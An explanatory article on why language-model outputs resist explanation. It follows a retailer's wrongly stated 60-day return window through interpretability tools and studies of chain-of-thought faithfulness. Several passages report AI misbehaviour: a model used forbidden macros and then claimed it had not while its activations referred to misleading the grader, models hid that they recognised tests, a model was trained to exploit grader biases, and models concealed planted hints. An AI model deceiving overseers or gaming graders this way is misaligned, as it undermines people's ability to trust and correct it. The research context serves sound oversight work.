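# Checking AI outputs that nobody can explain: guardrails, testing and human review

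## How a language model produces an answer, and what cannot be explained about it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, a set of instructions or a half-finished document, it computes which pieces of text are likely to come next and produces them one at a time. Companies use these models to draft customer emails, product descriptions, contract summaries and much other text that they publish or act on. The people who build the models usually cannot say why a given input led to a particular output, so businesses that depend on the output mostly use automated filters, tests and human readers to check it.

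Engineers call a system of this kind a black box because anyone can see its inputs and outputs, but nobody can explain how it turns one into the other. A linguistic study, *Looking inside the black box* (2025), traces the phrase to the Second World War, when British physicists carried a new radar component, the magnetron, to the United States in a sealed black metal box. The phrase became the name of a general problem in electrical engineering. In W. Ross Ashby's description of the problem in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), an engineer receives a sealed box with terminals, may apply any voltage to the inputs, and has to work out the contents from what appears at the outputs.

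### One reply, followed through the model

An imaginary retailer uses a language model to draft 10,000 replies a month to customers asking about refunds. The retailer accepts returns for 30 days after delivery, and its software gives the model this policy along with each customer's message. One customer writes that a pair of boots arrived six weeks ago and asks whether it is too late to return them. The model drafts a reply stating that it is not too late, because the shop accepts returns within 60 days. The figure 60 appears in neither the policy nor the customer's message.

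Before the model processes the message, software cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number, so the model handles only numbers. A token is a short string of characters, which can be a whole word, a punctuation mark or a fragment with no meaning of its own. For example, one common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with 359, 71 and 66291 (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026).

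The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that roughly encodes what the token might mean. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from the surrounding text into every token's vector. Keller and Eisenmann use the word "bat", whose vector may at first carry features of both sports and animals. If "baseball" appears earlier in the text, the animal features may drop out. In the retailer's case, attention has to carry the "30 days" of the policy to the place in the draft where the model needs a number, but nothing in the program's design guarantees that it will.

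The model uses two kinds of number. Activations are the values it computes while processing this message, and they differ for every message. Parameters are the multipliers that turn one layer's activations into the next layer's. Training fixed them, so they are the same for all 10,000 replies. Current models have billions or trillions of parameters, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed.

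At the end of the stack the model has a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If z(i) is the score of token i, its probability is

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the draft has reached the words "you can return items within", and only three continuations have scores high enough to matter: 3.0 for "60", 2.0 for "30" and 0 for "14". The exponentials are 20.1, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 28.5, so the probabilities come to about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. The software draws one token at random in those proportions, a step known as sampling (and one reason why the same question can bring different replies on different runs). It appends the token to the text and repeats the whole calculation for the next one.

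In this case the model draws "60". Every later token depends on it, and the rest of the draft fits the mistake: the boots qualify, and a return label is on its way. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before the reply, but they generate that text the same way, one token at a time.

### A complete record that contains no reason

An engineer who ran the model on their own machines could save every one of these numbers. They could then see that "60" was not a fluke, because the model gave it a much higher probability than the correct figure. If "30" had had a probability of 99.9%, the engineer could have blamed the error mostly on chance, but would still have had to explain the small probability of "60".

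The record is of little help beyond that. The score for "60" was 3.0 because the model multiplied certain activations by certain parameters and added up the results. Those activations came from earlier multiplications, and so on back to the tokens of the prompt. Every step is exact and repeatable, but the engineer never finds an entry that means "policy overlooked", "customer's hopes given too much weight" or any other reason for the answer.

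People can trace failures in ordinary software. If the retailer's replies came from a template, a programmer would search the code for the return window, find the line that sets it to 60, see from the version history who changed it and when, and change it back to 30. The programmer could then be confident that later replies from that template would give the right figure. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, a leading AI developer, draws the same contrast in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. His example is a food delivery app, which lets a customer tip the driver because a person programmed it to. He writes that developers who look inside a language model see "vast matrices of billions of numbers", and that nobody knows at a precise level why a model summarising a financial document chooses certain words over others, or why it occasionally makes a mistake.

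An algorithm, not a person, sets those numbers, the model's parameters, during training. It adjusts them a little at a time so that the model's output comes closer to a target. For most of training, the target is the next token in a huge body of text, largely from the internet. Further rounds, with sample instructions and ratings by human judges, push the model towards replies that people find useful. Nobody enters a rule about refunds at any stage. Bengio and colleagues add that such targets capture only part of what developers want. A good guess at the next word is often, but not always, an accurate answer to a customer.

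Keller and Eisenmann use a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr to show how much people know about language models and what they still don't understand. Marr held that understanding an information-processing system requires knowing what problem it solves, what procedure it uses, and what physical machinery carries out that procedure. Engineers understand a language model's machinery down to the logic gates. The program is a well-defined series of matrix multiplications, and developers chose the training target themselves. Yet models show abilities and behaviours that nobody can predict from all this. People don't know the procedure that the trained parameters carry out when a customer asks a question, because the program specifies the multiplications but not what they accomplish together.

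Theory has not filled the gap. In *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of the theory of language models, Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) give two reasons. The models are so large that their training is very hard to analyse mathematically, and no single framework yet covers the behaviours that appear in large models but not in small ones.

### Three meanings of "why did it say that?"

A manager who sees the 60-day draft and asks "why did it say that?" could be asking which parts of the input mattered, which internal steps led to the output, or which training data produced those steps. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others.

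The influence of the input is the easiest to examine because it requires no access to the model's internals. The retailer can change "six weeks" to "two weeks", run the message again several times, and count how often "60" appears. If "60" almost disappears, the customer's phrase mattered, which might suggest a better way to word the prompt. The test would not explain how a mention of six weeks could raise the score of a number that appears nowhere in the text. Also, if two phrases in the message were each enough to cause the error, removing either one alone would change nothing, and the retailer might wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

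An account of the internal steps would describe the calculation in terms a person can follow. For example, in the middle layers the "30 days" of the policy might have failed to reach the position where the model needed a number, so a general pattern for friendly shop replies supplied one instead. To be faithful, the account has to name what actually caused the output, not just a plausible cause. Bengio and colleagues explain that such accounts are hard to produce because a model spreads information across its neurons, the small processing units that make up each layer, so researchers struggle to isolate the part responsible for a specific behaviour. Interpretability research, which tries to explain behaviour from a model's internal workings, has tools for this, but they require major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly.

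The model learned those internal steps from its training data, and researchers know a fair amount about the effects of such data in bulk. Gan and colleagues describe "data mixing laws", formulas that researchers fit on small models and then use to predict how a different blend of sources will change a larger model's average error on each kind of text. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which developers kept models from acquiring knowledge of biological threats by filtering material on the subject out of the training data. These results concern whole categories of text and average behaviour, so they cannot be used to trace a particular wrong sentence to the training documents that led to it.

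In many cases, there may be no single source page. Gan and colleagues report work by Shilov and others on "mosaic memory", in which a model can piece together a memorised passage from many training texts that overlap only in part. Many return policies on the web use similar wording, with windows of 14, 30, 60 or 90 days. Thousands of them could each have contributed a little to the retailer's "60", in which case there would be no single document to find.

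### Lack of access and lack of understanding

When people call a model a "black box", they may mean that we cannot look inside it or that we do not yet fully understand what we see there. A good deal of argument about AI comes from confusing these two complaints. James Henry (2026) distinguishes them in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, a blog post about a university event.

The retailer has the first problem. Like most businesses, it sends text to a closed model through the developer's interface and gets text back, while the parameters and activations stay on the developer's computers. This puts the retailer in almost the same position as Ashby's engineer. Ashby concluded that an observer can learn about a sealed box only from the record of its inputs and outputs, and that different arrangements of parts inside could produce the same record. The retailer could study its 10,000 replies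 a month for years and get quite good at guessing which messages cause trouble, but still be unable to say what happens inside the model when they do.

More access would help with some of this. Scientific American's *Why We Need to See Inside AI's Black Box* lists the learning algorithm, the training data and the finished model as things a company can keep hidden. Developers often say little about the data in particular. In a transparency report hosted by Stanford University, for example, Anthropic gives its sources only by broad type: public web pages, data licensed from other companies, and model-generated text. Some developers do publish their models' parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can then record every activation.

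| | Retailer using a closed model | Anyone who holds the parameters | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Probability of each token | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Parameters and activations | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | Broad description at best | Usually a broad description | Yes |
| Reliable account of why one reply came out as it did | No | Usually not | Usually not |

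The bottom row is the second complaint, which access does not resolve. A system whose algorithm, data and model are all open to inspection is sometimes called a glass box, but Scientific American notes that researchers describe aspects of even these systems as black boxes, because they do not fully understand how deep learning works. Henry objects to calling any model a black box if its parameters can be read. He compares such a model to a worm with 302 neurons. Biologists have had the worm's complete wiring diagram since the 1980s and still argue about its behaviour, yet nobody calls it a black box. His objection to the term is reasonable, but for a retailer that wants to know where "60" came from, it makes little difference whether the answer is being withheld or nobody knows it yet.

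The developers' own conduct suggests that the gap is real. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that, as of September 2026, every leading laboratory had a team working to understand what its own models were doing. *AI's black box may not be so black after all* (van Rooyen, 2026) reported that, two months later, a claim that the black box is easier to open than people had feared drew wide attention.

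Bengio and colleagues, who reviewed evidence published before December 2025, write that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a specific output. Researchers have managed it in some cases. As a consequence, Bengio and colleagues write, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour or consistently get its answers right. In mature safety-critical industries, by contrast, systems often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds. The lack of such assurances matters more to a business than the missing explanation itself. It makes it harder to design oversight, set standards for testing and decide who is liable when a system causes harm.

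Suppose the retailer wanted to promise that fewer than one reply in 100,000 would misstate the return window, whatever customers wrote. If the replies came from a template, a programmer could read the code and confirm that every reply takes its figure from the same correct line. But nobody can derive such an error rate from the model's parameters. The retailer can count the errors in replies it has already checked, but the resulting rate applies to next month's messages only as far as they resemble the earlier ones.

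## What researchers can read from a model's internals

Interpretability researchers have built tools that turn a model's activations into named concepts, diagrams or sentences. These tools sometimes give a correct and useful account of an output, but more often the account is partial, and some of it may be false.

### Neurons that seem to do several jobs

The obvious place to start is a single neuron, which combines the numbers it receives into one number. That number is large for some inputs and close to zero for others. If every neuron responded to one recognisable thing, an engineer could label each one ("return policy", "number of days", "hopeful customer") and see which were active when the model produced "60".

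Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call them polysemantic. In InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model on which researchers tried out many of their methods, one neuron responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. An engineer who found a polysemantic neuron active at the word "60" could not tell which of several things it was responding to.

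The usual explanation is superposition. A network may need to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a pattern across several neurons, and these patterns overlap. This works well as long as few of the concepts occur together.

Two neurons can represent three concepts if each concept has its own pair of activations. Let cats be (1, 0), cars (−0.5, 0.87) and invoices (−0.5, −0.87). To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies the current activations by that concept's pair, adds the two products and ignores any negative result. If the input contains only a cat, the check gives 1 for cats and −0.5 for the other two, so the network detects only the cat. If the input contains a car and an invoice, their pairs add up to (−1, 0), and the checks for cars and invoices give 0.5 each, which is weaker but still detectable. A researcher who studied only the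 first neuron would call it polysemantic, because it takes part in representing all three concepts. A layer with thousands of neurons can hold a great many patterns of activation that barely overlap.

### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is the cause, researchers need to find the patterns and study those instead of the neurons. The standard tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that they train on recorded activations. It converts a vector of activations, x, into a much longer list of numbers, f, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from the list. Each entry in the list belongs to a fixed pattern called a feature. The rebuilt vector, x̂, is the sum of these patterns, each multiplied by its entry. In a common version, training minimises

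L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |f(i)|.

The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Researchers don't specify in advance which concepts the autoencoder should find. They collect the passages on which a feature is most active and name the feature after what those passages have in common.

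Naming the features takes judgement, the rebuilt vector never exactly matches the original, and some concepts may have no feature. A list of active features also doesn't show how the model uses them. The engineer might learn that a feature for return windows was active just before "60" without learning whether it affected the choice.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of which features led to which others as a model produced one output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues set out the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completed with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out the state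 first and then the capital.

The researchers first build a replacement model, which keeps the original's attention mechanism but substitutes features for its neurons. The features come from a relative of the sparse autoencoder, trained to reproduce what the neurons compute. The version for Haiku has up to 30 million features. The imitation is rough. The best replacement for a smaller research model chose the same next token as the original for 50% of test prompts, which excluded the easiest cases.

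The researchers then correct the replacement model so that its output exactly matches the original's on the prompt under study. At each point, they add back the difference between the two models as an "error node", which nobody can interpret, and they fix the attention patterns at the original's values. Because these corrections force the outputs to match, the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

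Next they calculate the edges, the arrows that connect the features. The strength of the arrow from feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activity of the first feature on this prompt and w(s→t) is the weight of the connection. If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 2 to that feature's input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. An algorithm therefore removes the parts that matter least to the output, typically cutting the number of nodes tenfold at a cost of about 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes may remain, and researchers sort them by hand into groups with similar meanings.

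On the Dallas prompt, the graph contained a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", which together with "capital" favoured "Austin". It also contained a shortcut that skipped the state. Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas step helped to cause the answer, as a faithful explanation requires.

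Lindsey and colleagues estimated in March 2025 that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published were successes, and they wrote that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The retailer's prompt would be a hard case because it contains instructions, a policy and a customer's message, and graphs become harder to read as prompts get longer.

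Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph shows what information attention moved from one word to another, but not why it moved that information rather than something else. Ameisen and colleagues had a model complete the acronym of an invented "National Digital Analytics Group", and the word "National" had almost no influence in the resulting graph. They suspect that the word acted mainly by changing the attention patterns, which the method does not explain. If the retailer's draft went wrong because attention failed to carry over the "30 days", a graph could show which features favoured "60", but not why the policy had no influence.

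### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer tool from Anthropic that describes activations in sentences. It consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives one activation vector in place of a token's vector and produces a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, reconstructs the activation vector from this text alone. If the reconstruction is close to the original, the text must contain much of the original's information.

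Write h for the original vector, z for the verbaliser's text and R(z) for the vector that the reconstructor computes from it. Training adjusts both models to reduce the loss

L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²,

where E stands for the average over many activations and texts. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation vector. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always produced the average vector would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average vector gave an error of 0.50 and the tool's error was 0.15, the score would be 0.7. Anthropic's tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

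The loss does not reward text for being true or even readable. To get readable text, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both models on passages paired with summaries written by another Claude model. This step alone usually brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises the score further by rewarding the verbaliser for texts that lead to better reconstructions.

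As with attribution graphs, the researchers can test a description by intervening on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 had completed a rhyming couplet with "rabbit", and the tool's description of the activations at the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the description to be about a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference between them to the model's activations. The model then stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and often ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house", though the intervention worked only about half the time.

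### Replies in the wrong language

In the same paper, researchers used the tool to investigate why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation, the model replied in Russian to a user who had written only in English and had mentioned vodka. The word "vodka" does not seem to have caused the switch, because the tool's descriptions referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". In all five conversations they examined, each with a switch to a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply long before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

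According to the descriptions, the model was treating the user as someone whose first language was "really" Russian. The researchers suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the responses in the original language, which would have taught the model to guess a user's native language from faint clues. They later found training examples of this kind.

The explanation let the developer go to the faulty data, which a customer could not have done. Without it, the developer might have blocked Russian replies to English messages, then Spanish ones, and so on for every language that caused complaints.

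In another case, closer to the retailer's problem, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and used that instead of the tool's result. An attribution graph supported this account, showing that features for numbers ending in 91 outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92. The retailer's model might have produced "60" in a similar way, with a familiar figure outweighing the one in the policy.

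### How much of a description is true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model judge each claim in the descriptions against the passage that the activations came from. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a passage's theme were true, compared with 28% of claims that named a person, place or other entity and 24% of claims about specific details such as quotations. False claims were usually related to the passage's subject. For example, one description named a chronicle of a Korean dynasty that the passage, which was about Korean historical records, never mentioned.

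Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for repeated themes and distrust individual details. If the descriptions around "60" kept mentioning generous return policies, the retailer could take that as a lead. If only one mentioned a named competitor's 60-day offer, that detail would more likely be false than true. The percentages also cover only claims about the input text, which anyone can check directly, unlike claims about what the model was "considering".

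Good reconstruction does not solve this problem. Researchers retrained the tool on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and ran it twice, starting once from ordinary summaries and once from summaries that another model had written to contain many false statements. They then had a model judge what share of the claims in the resulting descriptions were true.

| | Ordinary summaries | False statements |
|---|---|---|
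| Variance explained before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after it | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after it | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The tool that started from false statements reconstructed the activations almost as well as the other one, although more than 99% of its claims were false. One possible reason is that the last part of a description usually quotes the final token correctly, and the reconstruction depends mostly on that part. Another is that the false claims vary with the text in regular ways, which the reconstructor can learn to decode.

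The experiment used a small, fairly old model and less training data than Anthropic used. Anthropic's tool for Opus 4.6 produced a much larger share of true claims with a slightly lower reconstruction score, 0.61, so users cannot judge from the score how far to believe a description. In the Russian case, the changed prompt and the faulty data were the evidence that mattered, and the researchers obtained both without relying on the tool.

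### The dispute over "already clean" networks

All these tools study a model through a second model, because researchers had concluded that the neurons themselves were too tangled to read. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this conclusion was wrong. This is the claim mentioned earlier, which drew so much attention to the black box that autumn. Cammarata writes that he had helped establish the old view, and that he and others had misread the evidence for it.

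Cammarata starts with the neuron for cats and cars. It responds to a V shape that both share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. He also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer, but he reports that 99% to 100% of those in the new version are easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks used superposition when they ran short of neurons, the small networks should have mixed unrelated things together. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

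Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new functions from its old one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final result might think the neuron had two unrelated functions.

He estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. (Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative.) Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes much of the difference to better tools and newer models, but warns that the figure also depends on what counts as one job and whether weak activations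 are included.

The first reactions ranged from great enthusiasm to dismissal. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, put the share of the best models' internal mechanisms that researchers understand at below 0.01%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and said it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

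Potts had a point, since the essay calls itself a working hypothesis, but Goodfire published measurements three weeks later. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. For every token, they set the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one dominant role. The researchers also had AI agents write a short description of each tested neuron. Using these descriptions, another model distinguished passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

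Shone and Dunlap, who work with Anthropic, provide some independent support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026). They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in an open model from Meta was active for prompts about a password-cracking program and about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it made the model more likely to produce "John", since the program is called John the Ripper. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

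A model can need only a small share of its neurons and still need a very large number of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token. The number also rose with size in the three other families of conventional models, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

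The study also found that Goodfire's figure of 7.8% for the neurons kept leaves out one expert that is always active. With that expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12% were enough. These results suggest that reading a large model neuron by neuron would be a huge task, and a bigger one as models grow. They do not refute Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main job, because the study did not test what the neurons do.

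### From a readable neuron to an explained reply

Suppose Cammarata is right and every neuron in the retailer's model came with an accurate label. When the model produced "60", the engineer might see thousands of active neurons with labels such as "return window", "number of days" and "friendly customer service". Most would also be active in a draft that correctly gave 30 days. The labels would describe what the model represented, but the engineer would still need to work out which neurons had raised the score of "60", how they had combined, and why attention had not brought in the figure from the policy.

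Combinations of neurons matter because models seldom store a fact in one place. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons. These neurons mostly represented related concepts, so a person could still make sense of them, but no single neuron contained the answer. The 286,000 neurons in the Gemma count are the number needed to keep the model's predictions in general nearly unchanged, and not all of them would matter to a particular word. inneratom-ai credits November 2025 work by Transluce, another research group, with showing that researchers can trace behaviour to small sets of neurons and that the resulting accounts can be faithful.

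Hilton's 0.01% is a rough guess at how much of a model's whole mechanism researchers understand, while Cammarata's 90% is an estimate of how many of its parts have a describable job, so the two figures are compatible. Similarly, the 95% accuracy that Tigges and colleagues report is for predicting when a neuron fires, whereas a business cares about whether the reply is correct. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) points out that interpretability was originally meant to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour in new situations, which is a harder test than describing neurons on familiar text.

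### Who uses these tools

The clearest documented uses of these methods are at the companies that build the models. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in words, to examine Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. During training, Anthropic told Mythos Preview to complete a task without macros, which are small automated scripts. The model used one anyway and added a line stating that it had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions of the model's activations referred to misleading the grader. The autoencoders have also picked up signs that a model recognised it was being tested but did not say so.

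In a more controlled trial, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had secretly trained to exploit the known biases of an automated grader. Agents that had a natural language autoencoder could find the root cause of the model's behavior even without the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not help, because they had features for individual quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected those quirks.

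Google DeepMind's interpretability team has shifted from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to solving specific problems and measuring the results (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025).

Monitoring is the use that would matter most to an ordinary business, because a monitor can run on every output without a researcher to interpret it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons in open models whose activity indicates harmful text. These neurons usually detected such text better than a keyword search but less well than classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples. A business with a few thousand labelled examples would therefore probably do better to train a classifier than to look for neurons. Harmful text is also easier to detect than a wrong return window, because a model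 that confidently produces "60" may show no sign of the error.

To use any of these methods, the retailer would have to switch to an open model and run it on its own machines. Anthropic has released the code for natural language autoencoders and finished versions for several popular open models. With these, the retailer could get a description of the activations at "60" within minutes. It would have to test that description before relying on it to fix anything, for instance by changing the prompt and running the model again.

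## Whether a model's account of its own reasoning can be trusted

The retailer can ask the model, without any special tools, why its draft promised 60 days. The answer will be in clear, confident English, but it is generated text, just like the draft, and may have little to do with the calculation that produced "60".

### Asking after the fact

When an employee types "Why did you write 60 days?", the software gives the model the whole conversation, including the draft, and the model continues the text as before. It might write that it misread the policy, or that it confused the standard terms with a holiday offer. Both are likely continuations because a person could plausibly write either after such a mistake. Nothing checks the explanation against the activations from the original run. If the employee asks again in a new session, the model may give the other explanation.

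Lindsey and colleagues, who used attribution graphs to trace the Dallas answer, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it did simple arithmetic clearly didn't match its computation. The model correctly gave 95 as the sum of 36 and 59. When the researchers asked how it got there, it described the method that children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. In the graph, some features responded to a number near 36 plus a number near 60, and put the total roughly in the low nineties. Others worked like an entry in an addition table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these features produced 95 without any feature carrying a 1.

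A likely reason is that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Its training text contains many descriptions of carrying, so it can produce one, but nothing in training forced that description to match the way it adds.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses this case and offers a more general reason. A model does many things in parallel, while a written explanation is a single line of steps. To answer 24 ÷ 3, a model might recall the fact, use the 8 times table and carry out the division all at once, but its explanation usually describes one of these routes. If researchers block that route, another may take over and give the same answer. Barez and colleagues caution that the evidence for this comes mostly from smaller models.

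Explanations of this kind are also hard to act on. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an imaginary clinic that decides which patients with chest pain should see a cardiologist the same day. Its rule gives 1 point for an abnormal heart trace, 1 for a raised level of troponin (a blood marker of heart damage) and half a point for age over 65, and subtracts 1 if there is clearly another cause. Patients with at least 2 points see the cardiologist. A 70-year-old with an abnormal trace and raised troponin has 2.5 points, and anyone can see that a normal troponin result would have left the total at 1.5, below the threshold. When a doctor asks a chatbot what a normal result would have changed, it replies that it depends on the overall picture. Similarly, if the retailer's model explained that it had "taken the customer's circumstances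 into account", an employee could not work out from this what it would tell the next customer.

### Four tests for written reasoning

A chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, is a better candidate for an explanation than an account written afterwards, because only the chain of thought can affect the answer. Suppose the retailer's model wrote this before its draft: "The boots arrived six weeks ago, which is 42 days. The shop accepts returns within 60 days. 42 is less than 60, so the customer can still return them."

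Barez and colleagues set four conditions for calling a model's account of its reasoning faithful. One is causal relevance, which requires each step to affect the conclusion. An engineer could test this by changing "42 days" to "70 days" and letting the model continue from there. If it still told the customer to go ahead, the step did not affect the conclusion. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lanham and others in which a model explained why the square root of 144 is 12. The researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12", and the model still answered 12.

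Causal dependence means that the conclusion must come from the reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but their analysis of its internals showed that it had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4. Similarly, if the customer's hopeful question had already inclined the retailer's model towards "yes", the model may have written 60 because a 60-day window permits that answer.

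A complete explanation mentions every factor that was critical to the answer, but not every calculation the model made. Turpin and others gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts with example questions in which the correct option always had the same letter. The models then often chose that letter when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern.

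Soundness means that each step follows from the ones before it. Barez and colleagues describe a model that works out the long side of a triangle as 16, when it should be 13, and then uses 13 in the next step without comment. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer, so the model must have done some of the work outside them. They call all four conditions jointly necessary, but also write that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly and an accurate report of bad reasoning would be unsound too. The retailer's chain of thought is logically fine, but its second sentence is false.

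### Experiments with planted hints

Researchers rarely know the true cause of a model's answer, so they plant one and see whether the model mentions it. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, they conclude that the hint influenced the answer and check whether the chain of thought acknowledges it. Chen, Benton and colleagues ran the best-known version of this test in 2025. According to figures cited by Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, about 39%. In the remaining cases, the models gave some other justification for the new answer.

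*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment on 12 open models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of 35,856 attempts. Young measured acknowledgement of the hints in two ways. In the stricter measure, a Claude model judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The other measure counted any chain of thought that contained certain keywords, such as "professor", as an acknowledgement, and sent the rest to a panel of three models. The table shows the results for the five kinds of hint that added text to the prompt.

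| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, by the Claude judge | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is correct | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question's data list this option as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
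| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half of those cases the Claude judge did not find that the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion. A reader who saw the professor's name might easily think the model had been open about the influence.

The rates measured by the Claude judge also varied widely between models, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had almost no relation to model size. All 12 models date from early 2026 or before, so these figures may not hold for the strongest current models.

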